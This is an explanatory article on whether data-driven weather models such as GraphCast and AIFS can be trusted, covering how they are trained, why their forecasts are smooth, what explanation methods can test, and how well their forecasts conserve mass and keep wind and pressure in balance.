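# Can weather models without built-in physics be trusted, and can explanation methods test what they have learned?

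## What is a weather model without built-in physics?

A data-driven weather model is a neural network that learns to forecast from a long record of past weather. Its designers do not build in equations of motion or conservation laws. In numerical weather prediction, the older method, a supercomputer starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves those equations forward in time. For decades, these physics-based models produced nearly every forecast for more than a day or so ahead. Neural networks have caught up since about 2022, and the best now match or beat physics-based models on most routine scores with a small fraction of the computation. Whether good scores are reason enough to trust a data-driven model is still an open question, and a good part of the argument depends on what "no built-in physics" means.

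### Forecasting from equations

A physics-based model rests on a handful of laws. The most familiar is Newton's second law, which for a parcel of air on a rotating planet reads

Du/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × u + g + F

Here u is the wind, ρ the density of the air, p its pressure, Ω the Earth's rotation, g gravity and F friction, and D/Dt is the rate of change moving with the air. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, the planet's rotation deflects it, gravity pulls it down and friction slows it. Other equations track mass, heat and water vapour, and the gas law relates pressure, density and temperature.

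Nobody can solve this system exactly, so the computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, approximates the equations from the values stored there, and moves everything forward a few minutes at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) on boxes about 0.1 degrees (roughly ten kilometres) wide, large enough to contain a thundercloud. For anything smaller than a box, the model uses a parameterisation, an approximate formula that estimates, for example, the combined effect of all the clouds in the box from its average temperature, humidity and wind. These formulas involve a fair amount of tuning, and modellers keep revising them. In the IFS upgrade of 12 May 2026, ECMWF (2026) reworked its convection and cloud scheme because the old one kept too much heavy rain in one place when it should have moved from sea to land.

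The equations also need a starting point, and no one measures the atmosphere everywhere. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026) report in *From space to forecast* that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available to the IFS. Most come from satellites, which measure radiation, not temperature directly. Data assimilation combines the observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which supplies a first guess for every box. The algorithm corrects the guess towards the observations, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the guess for a spot is 10 degrees, a thermometer there reads 13, and the thermometer's expected squared error is half that of the guess, the corrected value is 12. ECMWF's version of the method, 4D-Var, does this for the whole globe over a window of several hours. The next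 forecast starts from the result, called the analysis. Where observations are sparse, the analysis is largely what the physics-based model predicted.

Meteorologists can run the same procedure over decades of old observations, using one frozen version of the model, to produce a reanalysis, which is a gridded, gap-free and reasonably uniform record of past weather. Nearly every data-driven model is currently trained on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, which provides hundreds of variables for every hour on a quarter-degree grid. ERA5 uses IFS Cycle 41r2, the version in service in 2016, according to *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026). The GraphCast paper gives the cycle as 42r1, but ECMWF's own figure is better. ECMWF expects to release the first data from ERA5's successor, ERA6, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

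### One forecast through GraphCast

Much of the research into what these networks have learned concerns GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, so this section follows a single forecast through it. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) represents the weather at one moment on a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers. Five describe the surface: temperature, two components of wind, sea-level pressure and rainfall. The rest are six atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and geopotential, which gives the height of the pressure surface. The whole grid therefore holds about 236 million numbers for each moment.

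The model takes two such states as input, the present one and the one from six hours earlier. In early experiments, two states worked better than one, and a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. The model also takes in facts that can be looked up or calculated in advance, such as the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and year, the height of the ground, and whether each point is land or sea.

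The encoder then moves all this from the latitude-longitude grid, whose points crowd together near the poles, to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four in each of six rounds. They kept the edges from every round, so the mesh has short edges of around 110 kilometres and a few that span about 7,000 kilometres. Each node holds a list of numbers with no assigned physical meaning.

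Sixteen layers of message passing follow. In each layer a small neural network computes a "message" for every edge from the numbers at its two ends. Each node adds up the messages that arrive, and a second small network uses the sum to update the node's own numbers. Neighbouring regions interact through the short edges, while the long ones let information cross an ocean in one hop. Finally the decoder maps the mesh back onto the grid, where it produces the change over the next six hours, Y, which the model adds to the present state X:

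X̂(t+1) = X(t) + Y(t)

After this first step, the model repeats the process with its own prediction as the newer input and the present state as the older one. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. This kind of forecasting is called autoregressive, and its drawback is that any error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. The whole run takes under a minute on a single Google TPU chip. ECMWF's ten-day forecast took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores, though at finer resolution.

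The network's computation at each stage depends on 36.7 million parameters. Lam and colleagues set these by training the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. They ran the model on a past state, compared its output with the ERA5 state six hours later, and squared the differences. They then averaged the squares, with weights that depend on the vertical level, and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the average. Later in training, they ran the model on its own output for up to twelve steps, or three days, and scored the whole run, still using only the squared difference from ERA5.

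### Why the forecasts come out smooth

That objective can favour a forecast of weather that cannot happen. Suppose a storm will pass over one of two towns, each equally likely, with wind of 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecast of 30 in the first town and 10 in the second is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 in both towns, for a total squared error of 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of 20 in both towns is always wrong by 10 in each, for a total squared error of 200, half that average.

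The general rule takes one line. If x is the uncertain outcome and a the forecast, then

E[(x − a)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − a)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast, so the best a is E[x], the average over all outcomes possible given the inputs. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that training on absolute error replaces the mean with the median, which causes much the same smoothing. Verification specialists call the mechanism the double penalty, because a sharp front forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both there and where it should have been.

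Possible futures diverge with time, so smoothing should increase with lead time, and it does. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast over more autoregressive steps improved its long-range scores and also blurred its forecasts. On weather from 2018, GraphCast had a lower root mean square error (RMSE, the usual measure of forecast error) than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. Blurring could have produced this advantage, because HRES solves equations, does not blur, and is fully exposed to the double penalty. To test this, Lam and colleagues fitted the best possible blurring filter to each model and scored both again. GraphCast still led on 88.0% of the combinations, so its advantage did not come mostly from blurring, although a forecast with a low RMSE can still lack sharp fronts.

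Developers have since changed the loss. In July 2026 the US National Weather Service announced, in *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), that its descendant of GraphCast had replaced the point-by-point squared error with a loss in spherical harmonics, which split a global field into waves of different sizes, much as a sound can be split into frequencies. It reported less blurring and better hurricane intensities. Another remedy is to train the network to produce a set of differing forecasts and score the set as a whole, which removes the incentive for each one to stay near the average. More realistic forecasts do not always score better, however. When ECMWF upgraded its single-forecast model in 2026, *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reported less smooth fields and a far more realistic pattern of rising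 and sinking air in the tropics, but these gains did not carry over directly into better verification scores.

### What "no physical priors" means

A physical prior is physical knowledge that designers deliberately build into a model, such as a conservation law, a balance condition or an equation solver. Researchers who describe GraphCast as free of priors mean that it doesn't solve governing equations and that nothing in its structure or loss penalises forecasts that violate them.

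GraphCast's design does not force its forecasts to obey physical laws. The vertical distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the temperature of the air between them, since warm air takes up more room. GraphCast predicts heights and temperatures as separate outputs, and no part of it forces them to be consistent. Nothing stops it from creating or destroying water between steps. Sound travels about 7,000 kilometres in six hours, and no pressure signal goes much faster, yet the long edges of the mesh allow a change in the input over Australia to alter the six-hour forecast for Spain. If GraphCast's forecasts satisfy these physical constraints, it is because doing so reduced its error on the training data.

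Physics still enters the network, mainly through the training data. ERA5 combines observations with forecasts from a physics-based model, so its states already nearly satisfy the equations. A network that reproduces those states well will inherit much of that consistency, along with the faults of the physics-based model, which dates from 2016. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their evaluation because ERA5's rainfall has known biases. Beucler and colleagues attribute part of AI models' difficulty with tropical cyclone intensity to ERA5.

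Design choices also build in knowledge. People who understood the atmosphere chose temperature, wind, humidity and geopotential as the variables, and added sunlight and the height of the ground. The mesh encodes that the Earth is a sphere and that nearby places interact. A network given the same million points in shuffled order, without their positions, would have to learn the geography from the data.

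Some newer models also impose simple limits. ECMWF's AIFS, for example, now keeps rainfall from going negative and keeps fractions between zero and one. These limits apply to individual values and do not enforce conservation of mass or energy. Hybrid models build in much more physics by solving the large-scale equations and learning the rest. GraphCast's data and layout contain a lot of physics, but the model enforces no physical law.

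### Which models are in service

By late 2026 data-driven forecasts are routine at several centres. ECMWF has run the single-forecast version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally since February 2025, and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of both went live in May 2026. The ensemble runs four times a day, out to 15 days, on a grid of about 31 kilometres. Both run alongside the IFS and have not replaced it. Version 2 is the first to forecast wave height, and Clare and colleagues report errors about 10% below those of the IFS.

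In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced AIGFS, a version of GraphCast trained further on NOAA's own analyses. Shi (2026) reports a statistically significant gain over NOAA's physics-based GFS in anomaly correlation for geopotential height. Anomaly correlation measures how well the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the actual one. In *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, NOAA claims that the ensemble version gives an extra day of useful forecast over the physics-based ensemble. NOAA gets still better results by combining 31 members from each ensemble.

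Germany's weather service has a data-driven model called AICON and Canada's has GEML, and both supply real-time forecasts. Britain's Met Office, in *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, describes its FastNet model as comparable in RMSE to its physics-based Global Model but not yet operational. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, a comparison project with forecasts from 11 institutions, note that current AI models cannot directly replace physics-based ones because they produce only some of the fields that national services need.

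Nearly all of them also start each forecast from an analysis made by a physics-based system. The IFS upgrade of May 2026 showed that a change in these analyses can make the forecasts worse. The upgrade improved the IFS itself, but when ECMWF ran existing data-driven models from the new analyses in advance tests, those with a final round of training on the old analyses got worse, GraphCast most of all. For the first version of AIFS, errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained AIFS on samples of the new analyses, which restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, and stopped running GraphCast and the other outside models in real time.

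ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a real-time prototype that learns only from observations, not reanalysis. To make a forecast, it steps through the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour windows, without using an analysis. So far it uses only some of the available instruments.

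## Why are such models distrusted, and how is explanation supposed to help?

People who distrust data-driven weather models usually call them black boxes. Anyone can inspect what goes into GraphCast and what comes out, but the parameters in between have no individual meaning that a meteorologist could check. The term "black box" covers several worries, and resolving one can leave another unresolved. For example, a forecaster wants to know whether a particular storm forecast is inaccurate, while a scientist may want to learn how storms work.

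### Will the skill survive new conditions?

A network can forecast well by relying on patterns that hold in its training record but fail outside it. For example, a long spell of high pressure in summer usually dries the soil, and dry soil makes the air hotter because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. A network could therefore learn to forecast heat from the pressure pattern alone. Its forecasts would usually be accurate, but they would be too hot when high pressure settled over ground soaked by an unusually wet spring. This example is hypothetical, but GraphCast does not take soil moisture as an input, so it would have to infer how wet the ground is from the air above it and the last few hours of rain.

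Alan Thorpe, a former Director-General of ECMWF, made physics a condition of trust in the title of his *Nature* article, *To ensure trust, AI weather-forecast models still need training in physics* (2025). Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues explain the reasoning in more detail in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (2026). The designers of a physics-based model build in balances such as the conservation of mass, so we have reason to expect the model to maintain them in weather no one has seen. A neural network can at best learn to maintain them during training. Even if it did so in a hundred test storms, its structure would give us no reason to expect the same in the next one.

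The usual defence of these models is that observations test every forecast within days. If a model depends on a fragile shortcut, it should go wrong somewhere on the globe fairly soon, and nobody needs to look inside it to find out. In October 2025, more than 200 experts met to discuss how to evaluate AI forecasts before they enter service. The World Meteorological Organization's account of the meeting, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), treats trust almost entirely as a matter of verification, the systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened.

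Daily scoring provides less evidence than it seems to, though. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, so successive forecasts are not independent tests, and developers can fairly test a data-driven model only on years outside its training data. For both reasons, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues used 122 forecasts in their comparison project, started three days apart through 2024. A model with a true serious-failure rate of 2.4% would have about a 5% chance (0.976 to the power 122) of completing all 122 without a serious failure, so a clean record could not comfortably rule out any rate below that. Because a global forecast covers many places at once, it includes enough tropical cyclones to check, even though they are rare in any one spot, but not enough cases of weather that is rare everywhere.

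Average scores can also hide the failures that matter most. According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, two of three AI models outperformed a physics-based model across all the weather of 2020, but all three did worse than it on heat extremes. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) adds that RMSE gives little insight into whether a forecast contains the physically consistent structures behind dangerous weather. When developers train a network on the same score they later use to judge it, a good result partly reflects how well they optimized the network for that score. Bröcker and colleagues list this circularity among the field's open questions.

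### Can anyone trace an error?

ECMWF's modellers could tackle the IFS's lingering heavy rain by reworking the part of the model that produces it. GraphCast has no such part, and ECMWF retrained AIFS after the 2026 change in its analyses without having to find out which of the model's calculations had gone wrong. Bröcker and colleagues attribute the difficulty of tracing a network's errors to its lack of built-in constraints. When a physics-based model breaks a balance that its designers built in, they know that the design or the code contains a mistake, but they learn very little about where to look when a network breaks the same balance.

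Physics-based models are hard to follow too, as some who raise this objection admit. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a review of explanation methods in the Earth sciences, that opacity is arguably a feature of any sufficiently complex model, including numerical weather prediction. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues give an example from their 2024 forecasts. The temperature about five and a half kilometres up drifts colder with lead time in Brazil's physics-based model and slightly warmer in Britain's and Germany's. The centres that built these models are still looking for the causes.

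Physics-based models are also partly fitted to data, because modellers choose many of the numbers in their parameterisations partly to reduce forecast errors. Training a network does the same on a larger scale. A cloud formula tuned to today's climate may therefore fail in a different one, which is the same concern critics have about GraphCast. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues write that forecasters generally take certain qualities of physics-based forecasts for granted, "perhaps unjustifiably", and Bröcker and colleagues warn that AI models may be held to a higher standard than physics-based ones.

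This narrows the gap a good deal, but I would not say it closes it.

A modeller looking for the cause of a warm drift in a physics-based model can print out the heating from sunlight, clouds and turbulence separately and see which is wrong. GraphCast's internal values are not labelled by physical process.

### When should a forecaster overrule it?

Decades of development and validation have built confidence in physics-based models, partly by showing forecasters where those models go wrong (Higgs, 2026). Data-driven models have no such history. A wrong forecast can have serious consequences, since storm warnings and emergency responses depend on forecasts. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), a study of storm detection in satellite images, describes lack of trust as a primary obstacle to using machine learning in operational forecasting, and aims for algorithms with as few unknown failure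 modes as possible.

Known failures are much less of a problem, and forecasters can learn about them without examining how a model works internally. They know, for example, that AI models tend to make tropical cyclones too weak. When Storm Ciarán hit Britain and France in November 2023, AI models generally predicted its track correctly but got its strongest winds wrong. A forecaster who remembers that can correct for it next time.

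This kind of experience soon goes out of date, however. ECMWF replaced the first version of AIFS after 15 months. Retraining can change any parameter in the network, so a new version may have new weak spots that a list of changes would not reveal. Some faults also don't show up in the scores. Bröcker and colleagues give the example of rain over a desert, which skilled people typically notice by looking at the map.

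### Does it teach anyone about the weather?

A scientist using a physics-based model can flatten the Alps in the model, rerun a storm to see what the mountains contributed, and trace the change through the equations. According to AI Magazine (2026), Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's Chief AI Officer, values these models partly because they help forecasters understand why the atmosphere behaves as it does. A neural network's forecast doesn't come with such a step-by-step explanation. In a review of AI for atmosphere and ocean science, Luo (2026) wants explanation methods to supply "mechanistic insight" as well as trust.

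Someone who only needs to know whether to cancel a ferry can reasonably say that a reliable forecast is enough. Behaving more physically may even make a model less accurate. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) tests AI models that forecast and also "backcast", running from the present to the past. The backcasts were skilful, which appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics, and none of the models showed the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences grow rapidly into different weather. The paper attributes both results to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn the average effect of those motions on the larger weather, without the fast-growing errors that simulating them produces. When less of the fine detail was removed, the predictions became more physically realistic but less accurate. This held for systems ranging from a simple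 mathematical one to Pangu-Weather, a data-driven global model from Huawei.

Good forecast scores are a strong reason to trust a model on tomorrow's rain but a weak one for the climate of 2060, because nobody can score a 2060 forecast in time to use it. Confidence must then come from elsewhere, and for physics-based models much of it comes from their physical interpretability. Bröcker and colleagues note that AI may increasingly inform policy on these longer horizons, where verification is harder.

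### How far does the public trust AI forecasts?

In August 2026 the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reported on a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% would be confident making decisions based on physics-based forecasts, and about 40% based on potential AI forecasts. Some 78% rated physics-based forecasts as accurate, compared with 45% for AI. TechRadar's *Most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 11% were "very confident" in machine-learned forecasts and 30% in traditional ones. Its figures for overall confidence, 49.4% and 87.7%, are higher than the Met Office's. The Met Office's own account is safer to rely on.

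The Met Office does not yet issue purely AI forecasts, so most respondents were judging something they had never knowingly used, and their answers should not be read as a public verdict on black boxes. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1% had no view on physics-based forecasts. Edward Pope, who led the study, describes the attitude as "rational scepticism" in the absence of direct evidence. Presumably few of the 80% who trust physics-based forecasts could explain how the models handle clouds. They trust the forecasts because they have worked for them, and a similar record might do more for trust in AI forecasts than any explanation. The Met Office plans to repeat the survey, and it runs upgrades alongside existing systems before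 they go live.

After the Met Office issued a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those took action. People could be worse off with a more accurate forecast if fewer of them acted on it.

### Does the law demand an explanation?

Bröcker and colleagues write that explainability "will be required by law", crediting the remark to Anna-Louise Ellis of the Met Office. They support this with recital 27 of the EU AI Act, which describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability". This is weak support, because recitals explain the reasons for a law but create no duties of their own, and this one summarises ethical principles that it calls non-binding.

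The Act's detailed transparency duties, in Article 13, apply to high-risk systems, and Higgs and colleagues more carefully limit the point to those systems. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses such as biometric identification, hiring, policing and border control, but not weather forecasting. A weather model might still count as high-risk if a company built it into a safety component for the electricity supply or road traffic, which the list covers. An ordinary public forecast appears to fall outside Article 13, so the demand for explanation comes mainly from scientists and weather services.

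### Checking the physics through explanation

Higgs and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model and its components directly. Explainability is the degree to which they can approximately understand a black box by using further methods after training. A small linear regression is interpretable because its weights show how much each input counts. GraphCast is a black box, so finding out what one of its forecasts depends on requires an explanation method. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models in the first place.

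The hope is that explanation can show whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason. In *Making the Black Box More Transparent* (2019), McGovern and colleagues applied a range of explanation methods to models that predict hazards such as tornadoes and hail, and considered what the results meant physically. Jorge Baño-Medina and colleagues brought the same idea to global forecasting with a study of cyclone Xynthia, *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025). In outline, a researcher finds out which inputs a forecast depends on, works out from physics which inputs it ought to depend on, and compares the two. If they agree, the researcher concludes that the network has learned the physics and will go on using it. That conclusion needs three premises:

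1. The explanation is faithful to the network, meaning that it describes what the network actually computes.
2. The physical reference is correct and answers the same question as the explanation.
3. Agreement in the cases that someone has checked carries over to cases that nobody has checked.

A plausible explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. Suppose an explanation of a cyclone forecast highlights the warm, moist air feeding the storm. A meteorologist will find this convincing because it matches what she already knows about cyclones. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can fit a scientist's prior understanding and still misdescribe the model, and that experts can reasonably disagree about what an explanation shows.

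The second premise can fail even when the explanation and the reference are both right. If a model forecasts three millimetres of rain for every unit of moisture above normal, and today's moisture is exactly normal, the sensitivity of rain to moisture is three millimetres per unit, but moisture's contribution to today's forecast, measured from normal, is zero. A researcher who compared these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the explanation and the reference disagree. Higgs and colleagues avoided the problem by building a separate reference for each family of methods from a system of three known equations. For the real atmosphere, the reference usually has to come from a physics-based model, including its tuned formulas, or from expert judgement.

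The third premise raises the worry about new conditions again. Most of these explanations describe one forecast at a time, and a network that uses soil moisture sensibly in a hundred ordinary summers might still ignore it in an extraordinary one. Explanation still has an advantage over scoring, because a forecast can be right when two errors cancel, whereas a map of sensitivities may expose both. Each case therefore gives more information, but only about that case.

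### What a match and a mismatch permit

If the first two premises hold, a match shows that the network depended on its inputs in roughly the right way in the case at hand. How much this should raise confidence depends on how easily a network without the physics would have produced the same match. A check that nearly any network would pass tells us very little, however good the picture looks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network has learned the right relationship, and that such a network would pass the check 90% of the time. If a network relying on a shortcut would pass 80% of the time, perhaps because the method highlights the middle of the storm almost regardless of what the network learned, a pass raises the probability only to about 53%. If the shortcut network would pass just 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 90%.

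Drawing a conclusion from a mismatch does not require the third premise, because one case in which the network depends on the wrong thing refutes the claim that it always depends on the right one. But the mismatch may come from an error in the explanation or the reference, and even a real difference can be harmless. For example, the heights of pressure surfaces and the temperature of the air between them carry much the same information, so a network could rely on the heights where the reference relies on temperature. The results in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* suggest that some departures from physics may even partly explain why these models score so well.

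So a mismatch gives researchers something to test. They can look for or construct weather in which the network's dependence and the physical one lead to different forecasts, and see which forecast is right. In the summer heat example, they would look for high pressure over wet ground.

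## Do their forecasts obey the laws of physics?

Researchers can partly test whether forecasts obey physical laws without examining the network's internals. They can check whether the forecast wind, pressure and temperature fit together as they do in the real atmosphere, or alter the starting weather and see whether the forecast changes as theory predicts. Data-driven models pass many of these tests for large weather systems but do worse at small scales, where the most dangerous winds occur.

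### The laws and the balances

Conservation of mass is a strict law. Meteorologists write it as the continuity equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

The density of the air at a point rises only if the wind brings in more air than it carries away. Over the whole globe these gains and losses cancel, so the total mass of dry air stays constant. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre. A researcher can therefore calculate the total mass of dry air from a pressure forecast by subtracting the water vapour, which changes with evaporation and rain.

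The other relations are balances between forces, and they hold only approximately. In hydrostatic balance, ∂p/∂z = −ρg, the pressure difference between the bottom and top of a layer of air supports its weight. Combined with the gas law, this fixes the distance between two pressure surfaces, here those at 850 and 500 hectopascals (hPa):

Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R T ln(850/500)

Φ is geopotential (height multiplied by gravity), R is the gas constant for dry air, and T is the layer's average temperature, slightly adjusted for humidity. At 270 kelvin, the layer is about 4,190 metres thick, and each extra degree adds about 15.5 metres.

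Geostrophic balance links wind to height:

u = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y,  v = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds, and f is twice the Earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude. Away from the equator, large-scale wind therefore blows along the height contours instead of straight towards low pressure. At 45 degrees latitude, a pressure surface that drops 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres implies a wind of about 9.5 metres per second.

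Air circling a tight low also needs a force to keep it turning, which gradient-wind balance includes:

V²/r + fV = ∂Φ/∂r

In a hurricane at 20 degrees latitude, with a wind speed V of 50 metres per second at a distance r of 50 kilometres from the centre, the turning term V²/r is 20 times as large as the Coriolis term fV.

The real atmosphere departs from these balances, especially in storms, so a perfectly balanced forecast would be unrealistic. Researchers therefore compare a forecast's departures with those in a reanalysis or a physics-based forecast.

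### Mass, height and wind over ten days

Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF made an early case against the models in *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023, final version 2024). He split Pangu-Weather's winds poleward of 20 degrees into the geostrophic wind implied by its own heights and the remainder. Both parts were weaker than in ERA5 and weakened further as the forecast went on. He concluded that the model's winds and heights become increasingly inconsistent with each other.

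*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard set of such checks and applies it to ten-day forecasts from five models, started on every day of 2020. The models are ECMWF's physics-based HRES, the data-driven GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google. The drifts below are averages over the ten days, and the other figures are for day ten.

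| | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-air mass drift, % per day | +0.0003 | −0.0031 | +0.0023 | no data | −0.0001 |
| Water vapour drift relative to ERA5, % per day | −0.101 | +0.185 | −0.270 | no data | +0.018 |
| Energy drift relative to ERA5, % per day | −0.010 | −0.002 | −0.018 | no data | +0.003 |
| Geostrophic imbalance minus ERA5's, m/s | +0.17 | +2.08 | +1.76 | +28.79 | −0.50 |
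| Hydrostatic imbalance minus ERA5's, m²/s² | −1.7 | −19.5 | −12.3 | −33.6 | −11.9 |

GraphCast loses dry air equivalent to about 0.3 hPa of average surface pressure in ten days, too little for a forecaster to notice. At the same rate it would lose about 11 hPa in a year, so the error matters far more for climate simulation. The water errors are larger. GraphCast gains nearly 2% more vapour than ERA5 in ten days, and Pangu-Weather loses nearly 3%. However, HRES also loses water, and its energy drifts faster than GraphCast's, so solving the equations does not guarantee conservation. ERA5 also has small imbalances, because observations keep correcting it. NeuralGCM's tiny mass drift is weak evidence that it conserves mass, because the archive lacked its surface pressure and Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's instead.

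The hydrostatic figures are all negative, meaning the forecasts are closer to balance than ERA5 is. ERA5's imbalance comes mainly from interpolation between levels and from data assimilation, and Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the forecasts' smaller imbalance to smoothing. GraphCast's design does not tie heights to temperatures, so it must have learned this relation from the data.

The wind results are less reassuring. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather stay fairly close to ERA5, but FuXi's wind and height fields are inconsistent with each other. Some of FuXi's very large mismatch may come from noise in the heights, because geostrophic wind is calculated from height differences between neighbouring points. At 45 degrees, a one-metre height error between points 28 kilometres apart creates a false geostrophic wind of more than 3 metres per second.

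Pangu-Weather's excess imbalance also seems to contradict Bonavita, who found that its departures from geostrophic wind were too weak. The results may differ because Kasteleyn and colleagues included latitudes between 10 and 20 degrees, where the Coriolis parameter f is small and slight height errors produce large errors in the geostrophic wind.

### The energy missing from small scales

The kinetic-energy spectrum shows how much of the wind's energy belongs to waves of each size:

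E(k) = ½ Σₘ (|û(k,m)|² + |v̂(k,m)|²)

The wavenumber k is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so k = 20 corresponds to a wavelength of about 2,000 kilometres. û and v̂ are the strengths of each wave in the eastward and northward winds, and the sum covers all waves with the same k. At the scales of ordinary weather systems, energy falls roughly as k⁻³, so waves half as long have about an eighth of the energy.

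McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared these spectra for day-ten winds about ten kilometres up. Physics-based models generally had the expected shape, though Brazil's damped smaller waves too much. Every data-driven model had too little energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 kilometres. The Chinese weather service's model had too little even at 8,000 kilometres. Its developers had tuned it on forecasts out to ten days, and it had the lowest temperature errors of the data-driven models after day seven. Germany's data-driven model, trained on single three-hour steps, kept the most energy, but its errors grew faster.

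Bonavita, in *Data Assimilation*, uses a formula from 1988 that shows how much smoothing can help a score. For a forecast with no average bias,

MSE = F² + A² − 2 · ACC · F · A

MSE is the mean squared error, F and A are the typical sizes of the forecast and observed departures from normal, and ACC is the anomaly correlation. For a given correlation, the error is lowest when F = ACC × A. At a correlation of 0.6, a common minimum for a useful forecast, the best-scoring forecast has departures 40% too weak. Its RMSE is about 11% lower than that of a forecast with the same correlation and departures of the observed size, but it is no better at predicting where the weather will be.

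The hybrids in the comparison project are physics-based models whose largest waves are pulled towards a data-driven forecast. They recover most of the missing energy, but their temperature errors are 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the data-driven models that guide them.

### Winds in storms

Underestimating small-scale winds matters most when forecasters issue storm warnings. Karmouche and colleagues examined AIFS forecasts of Storm Éowyn in January 2025 and Storm Amy in October 2025. The model forecast the storms' tracks and broad fronts well but smoothed out the narrow bands of strongest wind. The ensemble version was more realistic but did not fully fix this.

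Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a larger test, in which Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and their colleagues simulated roughly 200 tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2025 with Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. Both models predicted tracks very well, and Aurora's intensities were close to ERA5's. Near the storm centres, however, the winds departed notably from gradient-wind balance, and both models tended to make the inner core too large. Such errors can make estimates of wind damage and storm surge wrong even when the track is right. Aurora's match with ERA5 on intensity is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest storms.

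Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, judge GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet more favorably. They also found weak winds, but the storms had realistic warm cores, air converging at low levels and consistency between fields. These results can both be right, because a storm can have a warm core and inflowing air while its wind and pressure are inconsistent near the eye. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) similarly found that height matched temperature well but wind poorly in Pangu-Weather's forecast of Typhoon Khanun.

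Noise can make a model look less physical than it is. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined Storm Ciarán. The gradient winds calculated for several data-driven models were so noisy that the researchers smoothed the fields first. After smoothing, they could not conclude that the data-driven models were less balanced than the physics-based ones.

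Smoothing out the noise does not help someone who needs the fine detail. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compares Bris, a regional model from Norway's weather service, with a physics-based regional forecast of Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Bris had good RMSE but disrupted several physical balances, mainly because fine-scale noise produced unrealistic gradients. At larger scales its fields were too smooth. A fast-changing storm would not satisfy gradient-wind balance exactly, so Pasquini and colleagues assessed whether Bris's departures from it were reasonable given the storm's dynamics and the departures in the physics-based forecast and the analyses. Because they studied only one storm, their results cannot show how often Bris fails this way.

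A forecast that makes a low too shallow should usually also make its winds too weak. For three storms that hit Britain in February 2020, Afargan-Gerstman, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models*, found weaker correlations between pressure and wind errors in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in the physics-based model.

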